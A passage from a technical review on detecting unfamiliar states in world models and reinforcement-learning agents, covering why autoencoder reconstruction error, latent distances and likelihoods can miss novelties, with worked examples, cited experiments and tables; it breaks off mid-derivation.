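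The same proof covers linear autoencoders, because a fully trained one keeps the same directions as PCA. It shows that undetectable points exist, but not that an agent is likely to encounter them. If a linear model keeps $d$ of $n$ directions, on average only a fraction $d/n$ of a random disturbance's squared length lies within them. For the sizes in Hansen and Wang's tokenizer, 4,096 of 150,528 directions, that fraction is 2.7%. A linear model of that size would therefore have a high reconstruction error on random static. A new object is harder to detect, because its edges, surfaces and colours are much like those in the training images, and the kept directions describe such features best.

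### Neural networks and the gaps between clusters

Most autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough outside the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear model there.

For example, suppose a small network for the diagonal data has an encoder that computes $z = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 + 2)$ and a decoder that returns $z/2 - 1$ for both coordinates. It reconstructs every training point exactly, and also (100, 100). For (−100, −100), $z$ is zero and the decoder returns (−1, −1), with a mean squared error of 9,801. Reconstruction error therefore detects unfamiliar points along the diagonal in the negative direction but not in the positive one. This difference can't be seen from the training error, which is zero at every point.

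Bouman and Heskes observed similar behaviour in trained networks. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points sampled from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. In one area well outside the data, the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. The same happened with points scattered around a curve. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented this.

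When the training points formed two clusters, both types of network, including the one with sigmoid units, had an area of low reconstruction error between the clusters. In the sigmoid network, the units that reconstruct one cluster overlap in that area with the units that reconstruct the other. The diffusion models in the previous section generated points in such gaps, and an autoencoder reconstructs these points with low error.

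Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST dataset. To look for unfamiliar images with low error, they decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error. One code far from those of the real digits produced a shape that resembled none of the three. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47, about 600 times as high. Another autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 1.61.

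These ratios overstate the practical danger because the decoder generated the anomalies. If the encoder maps a decoded image back to its original code, the decoder produces the same image and the error is zero. This doesn't apply to camera images, which the decoder didn't generate. The experiment proves that the model can reconstruct a meaningless shape with low error, but not that this would often happen with real objects.

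Bouman and Heskes add that the effect did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random seed that set the network's initial weights. Some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One region was harmless because it contained a slanted but legitimate 1. They conclude that autoencoders often seem to work well, but that nobody can tell from normal data alone whether a particular autoencoder will fail later.

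### When a substitution goes unnoticed

A substitution produces little error when the missing object is small. Take a colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels with values between 0 and 1. It contains an unfamiliar object of 4 × 4 pixels that differs from the background by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels. If the model draws plain background instead, the mean squared error rises by

$$\frac{4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 0.5^2}{64 \times 64 \times 3} = \frac{12}{12{,}288} \approx 0.001.$$

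Suppose the model's error on familiar frames is typically 0.0025, a deviation of about 0.05 per value. The missing object raises the total to 0.0035. If the error on familiar frames ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0045, any threshold low enough to detect the object will also flag many familiar frames. An 8 × 8 object would add 0.004 and a 16 × 16 object 0.016, so the same detector would easily flag either one.

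Small objects also carry little weight in training, as Murphy noted. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found that the original Dreamer often failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions, even when the task depended on them. This "object vanishing", as they call it, affected objects that were familiar from training. In a model with this fault, the usual reconstruction error already includes missing objects, so the error from one more is hard to detect.

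Later models fail in similar ways. *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) tested DreamerV2 on predicting frames of a robot arm reaching for a red block. DreamerV2 failed to capture the block's position, which changed on every trial. The paper's own model predicted the red block correctly but left out other blocks that were irrelevant to the task, even though its autoencoder reconstructed them in full detail. In that design, reconstruction error would be low even for objects missing from the predicted frames.

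*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) gives an example from a world model trained without a decoder. The researchers added one afterwards to inspect the latent states. In imagined sequences of a block-pushing task, irrelevant objects were almost completely missing. In those of a lifting task, they were either missing or in the wrong place, and the researchers suspect that the decoder hallucinated the misplaced ones. The evidence is a few example sequences, so it does not show how often this happens.

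Whether a monitor misses a small object depends partly on how it combines the errors of individual pixels. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) averages the error over small neighbourhoods and uses the highest average as the score for the image. In the example above, the neighbourhood with the missing object would score about 0.25, or 100 times the usual error. But a single badly reconstructed edge in a familiar frame can then trigger an alarm too.

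The other choice is the model's accuracy on familiar frames. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reaches 38.3 dB on familiar tasks, which is a mean squared error of about 0.00015, so an increase of 0.001 is more than six times the usual error. If the model substitutes a maze whose wrong walls cover a tenth of the picture and differ from the real scene by half the brightness scale, the error is 0.025, or about 170 times the usual level.

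### What broad training does to the alarm

Hansen and Wang compared their tokenizer with four publicly available ones trained on datasets several orders of magnitude larger. They tested each on ten tasks from their own training set and on the ten tasks they had held out. The last column converts the difference in PSNR between the two sets into a ratio of squared errors. A ratio near 1 means that the average error does not separate the two sets.

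| Tokenizer | Values in the code per frame | PSNR, familiar tasks (dB) | PSNR, unseen tasks (dB) | Squared error, unseen ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's | 4,096 | 38.3 | 17.3 | 124 |
| The same, after training on the unseen tasks | 4,096 | 39.7 | 38.0 | 1.5 |
| SD-VAE-MSE | 3,136 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 1.2 |
| Cosmos | 2,048 | 32.8 | 32.7 | 1.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | 4,096 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 1.0 |
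| DC-AE | 2,048 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 0.9 |

For Hansen and Wang's own tokenizer, the drop from 38.3 to 17.3 dB would clearly signal an unfamiliar state. This tokenizer redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a known one, so its hallucinations come with a large error on average. The result contradicts a general claim that hallucination prevents a reconstruction-based detector from flagging unfamiliar states.

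The Wan 2.1 tokenizer reconstructs the 200 familiar tasks and the ten other tasks almost equally well because it was not trained on Hansen and Wang's data. But if engineers combined it with a dynamics network, which predicts the future, and trained that network only on the 200 familiar tasks, the other ten would still be new to the network. Reconstruction error would stay normal however good or bad the network's predictions were.

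Hansen and Wang regard broadly trained tokenizers as a promising way to reduce perceptual hallucination, because they give the dynamics network a correct picture of the unfamiliar scene. But they also remove the reconstruction error that would have warned the operator. Training the tokenizer on the new tasks has the same side effect. For example, after training on trajectories without actions, the model reconstructed the new tasks well even though the planner's score had fallen.

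The table gives averages over sets of tasks, so the tokenizer could still redraw individual frames or even whole tasks well where the ratio is 124. Equal averages also don't prove that the errors overlap frame by frame. Hansen and Wang designed the comparison to find the best tokenizer, so it doesn't include detection scores, thresholds or false alarm rates.

### The dispute over the identical shortcut

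Researchers disagree about why autoencoders copy anomalies. You et al. attribute it to the "identical shortcut", in which a network passes any input, normal or not, to its output unchanged. Their simplest example is a layer that computes $y = xw + b$. Training rewards outputs that match normal inputs, which the layer can produce by setting $w$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to zero. It then reproduces anomalies perfectly too.

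Zhiyuan You and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a dataset of industrial products in 15 categories. They trained three types of network on all the categories at once to reconstruct features that another network had extracted from the images. The training loss kept falling, but defect detection peaked and then became much worse. Choosing the best moment to stop would require examples of defects, which are not available during training. When they trained a separate network for each category, detection continued to improve as the loss fell. They conclude that variety makes networks more likely to take the shortcut of copying their input, because copying is easier than learning what 15 kinds of product should look like.

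Cai and colleagues call this explanation wrong. They consider an autoencoder in which one linear layer compresses $D$ features into a code of $d$ numbers and another expands the code back to $D$ features. Perfect copying requires the product of the two weight matrices to equal the $D \times D$ identity matrix. This gives $D^2$ equations but only $2Dd$ adjustable weights, so they argue that no solution exists if $d < D/2$.

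*ShortcutBreaker* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different argument to reach the stronger conclusion that a network cannot copy every possible input if its code has fewer numbers ($k$) than the input ($n$). If it could, any small change in the input would produce an identical change in the output, so the derivatives of the encoder and decoder would multiply to an identity matrix of rank $n$. But the code limits the rank of that product to $k$, which is less than $n$.

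Both arguments rule out a model that copies every input, but a detector misses any anomaly that the model copies. Suppose the training data lie on the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1), and the code is a single number. This code satisfies the condition of Cai and colleagues, since 1 is less than 3/2, and the model fails to copy (1, 0, 0). But it copies (100, 100, 100) exactly. Bouman and Heskes make the same point with their digits, where a model with a code of only two numbers still accepted a meaningless shape.

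Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to the network's ability to generalise. Their disagreement with You and colleagues is therefore mostly about the cause and the remedy. The two groups also analyse different networks. The proof by Cai and colleagues depends on a narrow code, which the layer in You and colleagues' example lacks. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still describes the identical shortcut as a fundamental challenge. Some researchers use "identical shortcut" for any anomaly that survives reconstruction, such as the small hole in a hazelnut that remains visible in an example from *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering* (2025). The proofs do not refute the shortcut in that looser sense.

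Cai and colleagues propose making the code just large enough for normal images. A larger code may also describe lesions, and with a smaller one the model redraws healthy tissue badly. They tested codes of different sizes on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). The table gives the AUROC of reconstruction error for five of the eight sizes.

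| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers works best for the chest X-rays, but the best size for one dataset is poor for another, and even the best result on VinDr-CXR is only 0.613. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) points out that researchers still use test results to find the best size. A robot's operator could not do this for a kind of novelty that nobody has encountered yet. A world model also needs a larger code, because the controller needs details that four numbers could not hold.

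Hansen and Wang's comparison suggests that code size is only part of the explanation. Their tokenizer and Wan 2.1 both use 4,096 values per frame, but only Wan 2.1 reconstructs the unseen tasks well. The most obvious difference is the breadth of the training data, although the networks and training methods also differ. Variety alone did not make their tokenizer copy any frame it was given, since it was trained on 200 tasks and still failed on the new ones. One possible reason is that it learned to fill in hidden parts of each frame. Hoang and colleagues list such masking among the standard ways to discourage copying, but nobody has tested whether it explains this result.

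### Familiar frames with unfamiliar dynamics

Reconstruction error also stays low when each frame looks normal and only the dynamics have changed, as with the locked door in the lava example. Better training of the encoder and decoder cannot help, because they already reconstruct the closed door correctly.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested changes in dynamics with DreamerV3. In simulation, they increased gravity by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking, and they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, so that the same command turned the joint further. Their anomaly score is prediction error. The model forecasts 16 steps ahead, and the monitor later compares the forecasts with what happened, mostly in joint positions, speeds and similar measurements instead of images. The experiments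 therefore do not test the usual assumption they use to justify their method, that an autoencoder's reconstruction quickly deteriorates outside its training data.

Prediction error rose after both changes, but reconstruction error, which Domberg and Schildbach did not measure, might not have. After the increase in gravity, the figure fell to its knees and repeatedly tried to get up. An agent that learns to walk by trial and error has probably fallen many times during training, so these postures may well have been familiar.

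Their test with images, a simulated lunar lander, shows the difference more directly. They applied a sudden force that pushed the craft to the upper right. The model predicted that it would keep descending, so the predicted and actual images differed where the craft had gone. Later, the craft drifted so far to the right that it disappeared from the predicted images. An image of empty sky above the moon is plausible but was wrong here, and the monitor could detect the mistake because it compared the prediction with a real image.

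### High error in familiar scenes

A threshold must also allow for familiar scenes that are hard to reconstruct. Suppose a tenth of a familiar frame shows random static, with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If the code cannot store the static, the decoder's best output for that area is solid mid-grey. The mean squared error there is then 1/12, which adds about 0.008 to the error of the whole frame. This is eight times the contribution of the missing 4 × 4 object, even though the scene is familiar. Leaves, water and crowds cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

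*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes "complexity bias", in which an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well because they are simpler than its training data. A robot trained in cluttered rooms could therefore have an unusually low reconstruction error in a bare corridor it has never visited.

Reconstruction error thus depends on how difficult an image is to reconstruct as well as how unfamiliar it is, and sometimes difficulty matters more. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the AUROC for brain tumours was 0.366 when the model encoded each scan as a single number. A value below 0.5 means that the diseased scans usually had lower errors than the healthy ones. In Hansen and Wang's comparison, DC-AE had a lower average error on the unseen tasks than on the familiar ones, perhaps because the unseen tasks were slightly easier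 to reconstruct.

Prediction error has a similar weakness. In Domberg and Schildbach's robot-arm experiment, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was finding and lifting a ball under normal conditions. It fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place, and rose to about 1.0 after an elbow fault. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would also have stopped the arm during the normal lift.

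## Can reconstruction error be repaired, or replaced by a probability?

Some repairs add a second measurement that can detect unfamiliar inputs even when the model reconstructs them well. Others change the model or its training so that it reconstructs such inputs badly. A third approach replaces reconstruction error with an estimate of how probable the input is under a model of the training data. Most of the evidence comes from small images, so what it implies for world models depends largely on why each method works.

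### The distance of the code

The autoencoder for the diagonal points reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, but it gives that point a code far outside the range of the training codes. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, proposed measuring this. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training codes, and then the Mahalanobis distance of a new code $z$:

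$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

When the code is a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training points are spread evenly along the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), every familiar code is within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean, while the code for (100, 100) is 173 away. The novelty score is the sum of this distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out normal images. Computing it takes little extra work.

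Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one MNIST digit and treated the other nine as anomalies. Even with the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. For digit 3, it rose from 0.861 to 0.912. The gain could be much larger with a less suitable code size. With a code of 64 numbers, the AUROC for digit 2 rose from 0.696 to 0.937. But for digit 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802, and the combined score was also worse than reconstruction error for some digits when the codes were very large.

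The method can fail when the training codes form several clusters, because it describes them all with a single mean and covariance. If the codes form two tight clusters around −1 and 1, their mean is 0, so a new code at 0 has a distance of zero and seems more normal than any familiar code. Autoencoders can also reconstruct points in such gaps well, so both the distance and the reconstruction error can be low for a novel input. The codes of a world model trained on many tasks probably form many clusters, and Denouden and colleagues left the case of several normal classes to future work.

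The encoder may also give an unfamiliar image a familiar code. If it maps lava to the code for floor, the distance is normal and only the reconstruction error can rise. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in latent space do not always work. The method also assumes that the code was computed from a real observation. A predicted code can look ordinary even when the real scene is not, as with the car that jumped out of the hazard.

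### A decoder that can draw only familiar things

In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) changed what the decoder receives. Their autoencoder learns a memory of $N$ codes, $m_1$ to $m_N$, during training and keeps them fixed afterwards. For each input, it compares the encoder's output with every code and converts the similarities into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. It sets the smallest weights to zero and rescales the others. The decoder receives only the weighted average of the codes, $\hat z = \sum_i w_i m_i$.

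Because no weight is negative, $\hat z$ always lies among the stored codes. If the diagonal model's memory held only codes from the training range, its closest possible output to (100, 100) would be (1, 1), with a mean squared error of 9,801. Removing the small weights matters because a blend of many stored codes could still reproduce an anomaly.

The memory makes the model reconstruct an unfamiliar input as something familiar instead of copying it. When Gong and colleagues trained the model on the digit 5 and showed it a 9, it drew a 5 of similar shape. Adding the memory raised the average AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On three sets of surveillance videos, it raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.024. Another method, which predicts the next frame and compares it with the real one, did better on all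 three, although it also used optical flow and other techniques designed for video.

The memory adds almost no running time, but it can make familiar images harder to reconstruct, a loss that Bouman and Heskes describe as severe. In a world model, a controller that received $\hat z$ would act on the substituted scene, so the memory seems better suited to a separate monitor.

Another repair is to train the autoencoder on artificial anomalies. According to Bouman and Heskes, Astrid and colleagues add noise to normal images and train the model to return the originals, so that it learns to remove abnormal features instead of copying them. Bouman and Heskes consider the benchmark results promising, but note that Astrid and colleagues do not measure how much of the improvement comes from the model reconstructing inputs far outside the training data less accurately. Noisy versions of normal images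 stay close to those images, so this training does little to control how the model reconstructs a distant point such as (100, 100).

### How normalization penalizes low error elsewhere

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, address the gap in the training loss directly. Their normalized autoencoder converts the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density (the constant that scales the error is set to 1 here):

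$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)}\,dx$$

An input with low reconstruction error has a high density. Dividing by $\Omega$ makes the total probability 1, so low error on other inputs leaves less probability for the training data. Training minimises the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training data, which equals the average reconstruction error plus $\ln \Omega$.

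Suppose only three images exist. A and B each make up half the training data, and C never appears in it. If the model copies all three perfectly, each has a probability of 1/3 and the loss is ln 3, or 1.10. If the error on C rises to 3, its weight $e^{-\ell}$ falls from 1 to 0.05. A and B then have a probability of 0.49 each, and the loss falls to 0.72. An ordinary autoencoder would have a loss of zero in both cases, because its loss depends only on the errors on A and B, which are zero.

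With real images, nobody can calculate $\Omega$ by adding up every possible picture. But training needs only the direction in which to change the network's weights $\theta$, which is the negative of

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\nabla_\theta \ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}[\nabla_\theta \ell(x')].$$

The first term reduces the error on training images, and the second increases the error on images $x'$ sampled from the model's own distribution. If the model copies an unfamiliar image well, that image has a high density and should appear among the samples, so training then increases its error. This effect weakens as the image becomes less probable. In the example, the effect on C is proportional to its probability, which falls from 0.33 to 0.02.

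The method therefore depends on finding the unfamiliar images that the model copies well. The sampler starts from an image and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower reconstruction error, with some random noise. If it starts from training images and takes few steps, it may never reach a distant region of low error. Yoon and colleagues first search for codes whose decoded images have low error, then start the sampler from those images. In a test where one MNIST digit was the anomaly and the other nine were normal, this approach achieved an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder. The same loss achieved only 0.679 and 0.682 with two standard ways of starting the sampler.

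They also trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and tested them on plain grey images, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), faces (CelebA) and random noise. The table gives the AUROC. The last two rows are for generative models that use likelihood instead of reconstruction error.

| Detector | Plain grey | House numbers | Faces | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.655 | 1.0 |
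| Autoencoder trained to remove noise | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.669 | 1.0 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 1.0 |
| Glow | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.419 | 1.0 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.000 | 0.074 | 0.639 | 1.0 |

Training to remove noise made almost no difference here, while normalization helped on every set except noise, which all the detectors already identified. Normalization requires a new round of sampling at every training step. For the image datasets, Yoon and colleagues also had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first to get good results. Their images were at most 64 pixels wide, and those in the table were only 32.

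### Matching samples as well as errors

A 2025 particle physics paper, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, found that normalization can fail during training. The physicists wanted to detect jets (sprays of particles) that might contain dark matter. They described each simulated jet by eight numbers and trained on jets from events that produce top quarks. An ordinary autoencoder detected the unusual jets better early in training, but its AUROC fell to about 0.5 as its reconstruction of familiar jets improved. Reducing the code from six numbers to as few as two did not help, so the narrow code recommended by Cai and colleagues is not a general remedy.

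The normalized autoencoder had a different problem, which came from its loss. The loss compares the average error on real data with the average error on the model's samples, and training can keep lowering it by making the error on the samples larger. Both errors eventually grew without limit. The physicists then used a loss that is smallest when the two averages are equal. Training stayed stable for longer, but detection later got worse even though the averages remained equal.

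Equal averages are not enough, because two sets of points can have the same average error and lie in different places. Suppose the familiar data lie at 0 and 1, the model's samples lie at 0 and 10, and the error is 0.1 at every one of these points. The difference between the averages is zero, even though the model reconstructs the unfamiliar point at 10 as well as it reconstructs the familiar data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match the other. Here it is 4.5, because the half of the samples at 0 stay there and the half at 10 move 9 to reach 1.

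The new method minimises this distance. Training was stable, and detection was best when the distance was smallest, so engineers can use the distance to decide when to stop training, without needing examples of anomalies. The method detected anomalies at least as well as the best normalized autoencoder. The finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary autoencoder, but training it can take up to ten times as long as training the normalized one.

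The number of inputs is a more serious limit. With $n$ samples of $d$ inputs each, the error in an estimated Wasserstein distance can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error then takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or 256 times as many for eight inputs and about a million times as many for 20. A camera image has thousands of inputs. The physicists suggest averaging the distances along many one-dimensional projections instead, which avoids this growth, but their results are for eight inputs.

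### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

Other generative models calculate a probability density without using reconstruction error, but flagging inputs with low density can also miss unfamiliar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models can give higher likelihoods to images from another dataset than to familiar ones. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes this work as one of several in which models trained on CIFAR-10 failed to identify house numbers as unfamiliar. Yoon and colleagues reported the same reversal for PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.074, meaning that a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random familiar photograph about 93% of the time.

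One explanation is that simpler images get higher likelihoods, a finding by Serrà and colleagues that Yoon and colleagues cite. In a model that predicts pixels in turn, an image's log-likelihood is a sum over all its colour values, which are easier to predict in smooth areas. Suppose the model gives each correct value a probability of 0.5 in a smooth image and 0.1 in a detailed one. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the smooth image's log-likelihood is higher by 3,072 × ln 5, or about 4,900 nats, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

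Yoon and colleagues blame the design of these models, not likelihood itself, because their normalized autoencoder also defines a likelihood and detects house numbers well. But another model of the same general family, which also trains on its own samples, scored only 0.371 in their comparison.

Another explanation is that a distribution's typical set, the region where almost all its samples fall, can exclude the points of highest density. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it. The log-density at the centre is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed a test that flags inputs whose log-density is unusually high or low. Such a test could detect many of the house numbers, but not an unfamiliar image with an ordinary likelihood.

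Kamkari and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on low-dimensional geometry. A region can have a high density and still contain little probability if it is very thin. Suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over a square of side 1, and the remaining 1% evenly over a separate strip of length 1 and width 0.001. The density is 0.99 in the square and 10 in the strip. A point in the strip therefore has about ten times the likelihood of a point in the square, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the strip. Simple images could occupy such thin regions because they vary in fewer ways. Despite these proposals, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports that no general solution is known.

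### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even if a model learned the true density perfectly. An image is only one way to record a scene. An invertible change of format preserves all the information, so they propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, it should not change which scenes count as anomalies. But it does change their density. If $z = f(x)$,

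$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together. For example, suppose a sensor returns a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 0.2 at a reading of 0.1 and 1.8 at a reading of 0.9, so the dark reading looks more unusual. The sensor could record $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead, with the same light and no loss of information. With $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere and neither reading stands out. With $x^4$, the dark reading has a density of 50 and the bright one 0.62, so the bright reading looks more unusual.

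Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of variables can make the density uniform in any number of dimensions. The test for typical sets then fails too, because every input has exactly the average log-density. Le Lan and Dinh also construct changes of variables that give each point any density they choose.

The argument applies to inputs that are rare in the training distribution, because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is above zero everywhere. Yoon and colleagues define outliers as inputs with zero density, which the distribution rules out, and note that no invertible change of coordinates affects this definition. A perfect density would identify those outliers. But a trained model only estimates the density, and many models, including the normalized autoencoder, give every input a density above zero. The monitor then needs a threshold, and the ranking of inputs by density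 again depends on the coordinates.

A world model's encoder learns the coordinates of the latent space by training on reconstruction and prediction, which does not guarantee that unfamiliar scenes will have low density. The Mahalanobis distance does not change if the latent space is rotated or stretched, but it can change if the space is bent. Le Lan and Dinh recommend building explicit prior knowledge into the detector. For a robot, this might mean specifying that the grip of the floor matters but the colour of the walls does not.

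### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Learning theorists study whether any algorithm, whatever score it uses, could learn from samples of familiar data to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough samples, will almost certainly come close to the lowest possible error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the assumptions allow.

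Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove several impossibility theorems. They add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish cases where engineers can choose a large enough sample in advance from cases where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the sample size it needs depends on the unknown distributions. All the rows below assume that familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap.

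| Further assumption | Learnable with no limit on samples? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A smooth density for the familiar or the unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A convex familiar region (no holes or dents), in two or more dimensions | No | No |
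| A convex familiar region, and familiar data with a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

The first row is negative because any finite set of samples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. After four maze layouts, a fifth might be a normal maze that has not come up yet or a sign that something has changed, and there is no way to tell which from the first four.

If the size of the gap is known, a detector can accept any input that lies within $\tau$ of a training sample and flag all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the samples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take many samples. With $\tau = 0.1$, each sample covers a region at most 0.2 wide, so covering an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least $5^8$, or 390,625, samples.

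Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as these gaps. They expect gaps where the two kinds of data differ in meaning or style, or in the representation space of a suitably trained network. A world model's encoder may not be suitable, because it can remove the gap by encoding lava as floor.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. The locked door is such a case for any monitor that examines one frame at a time, whatever score it uses. The overlap disappears if the monitor instead examines each action together with the frames before and after it, because in training the right key always opened the door.

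## How do these detectors perform in running reinforcement learning agents?

A world model predicts the result of each action, and a monitor needs that prediction to recognise the locked door. Researchers have therefore trained agents with such models, changed the agents' surroundings during a run, and recorded how the models' errors changed. Most of these studies measure prediction error or latent surprise, the divergence between the predicted and inferred latents. Arguments for the detectors use plain reconstruction error more often than the tests do.

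### The argument from distance

Domberg and Schildbach give the clearest argument for reconstruction error. They describe DreamerV3's world model as essentially an autoencoder, with a latent space only as large as the training data require. A high error should therefore mean that the input is far from the training data. Because the policy learned from the same data, they assume that it also lacks the experience to act well wherever the model makes a noticeable error.

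Both steps can fail. As the linear examples showed, an autoencoder can copy some inputs no matter how far they are from its training data. The model and the policy can also fail on different inputs even though they share training data. For example, a new wall colour could raise the model's error without affecting the policy. Domberg and Schildbach did not measure distance from the training data or compare the size of the error with how often the policy failed.

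Their experiments measure prediction error over $n = 16$ steps instead. The model imagines the actions that the policy would choose as well as the resulting observations $\hat x$. Once those steps have passed, the monitor computes

$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|.$$

Besides the simulated walker, robot arm and lunar lander, they tested a real 600-gram quadcopter. It flew around the corners of a square with one-metre sides while the model predicted its position, speed, acceleration and rotation. In a simulated version of the flight, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed the craft, then peaked above 0.5. In the real flight, they hit the quadcopter with a broomstick. The error again peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level once the craft regained its balance.

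The error fluctuated more in the real flight than in simulation, even before the blow, because the simulation matched the quadcopter only approximately. The real quadcopter seems to have climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the predicted vertical speed was wrong throughout. Because the error responds to such mismatches, it helped the researchers find faults, including flipped coordinate axes, when they moved the controller from simulation to reality. For the same reason, a threshold chosen in simulation could cause constant false alarms in real flight.

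Some of the changes Domberg and Schildbach tried did not raise the average error above its usual noise, although individual readings often changed visibly. Averaging can hide one wrong reading just as it hides a small object in an image, so they suggest monitoring single readings or small groups of them. They also warn that prediction error does not measure danger. For a car, a sideways error matters more than an error along the road, because the driver can't correct it as directly.

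The study presents example runs but gives no fixed threshold, AUROC or false alarm rate. The runs show that prediction error can rise sharply after a disturbance, but not how reliably a monitor could detect one.

### A threshold computed at every step

Zollicoffer and colleagues object to tuned thresholds because choosing one requires some idea of the novelties to come. Their detector compares latent surprise with a second quantity that the world model computes at the same step. It needs four probability distributions over the latent state:

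| Distribution | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | The history and the image |
| $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ | The history only |
| $q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)$ | The image only |
| $p(z_t \mid h_0)$ | Neither |

Here $h_0$ is an empty memory. The first distribution, the inferred latent, uses the most information, so the method treats it as the model's best estimate and compares the other three with it.

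The derivation starts with how much the image helps when the memory is empty. Cross-entropy, $H(q, p) = -\sum q \ln p$, is small when $p$ gives high probability to the outcomes that $q$ favours. Writing $q$ for the first distribution, the help from the image is

$$G = H\big(q,\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - H\big(q,\, q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big).$$

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $q$. The entropy is the same in both terms and cancels, which leaves

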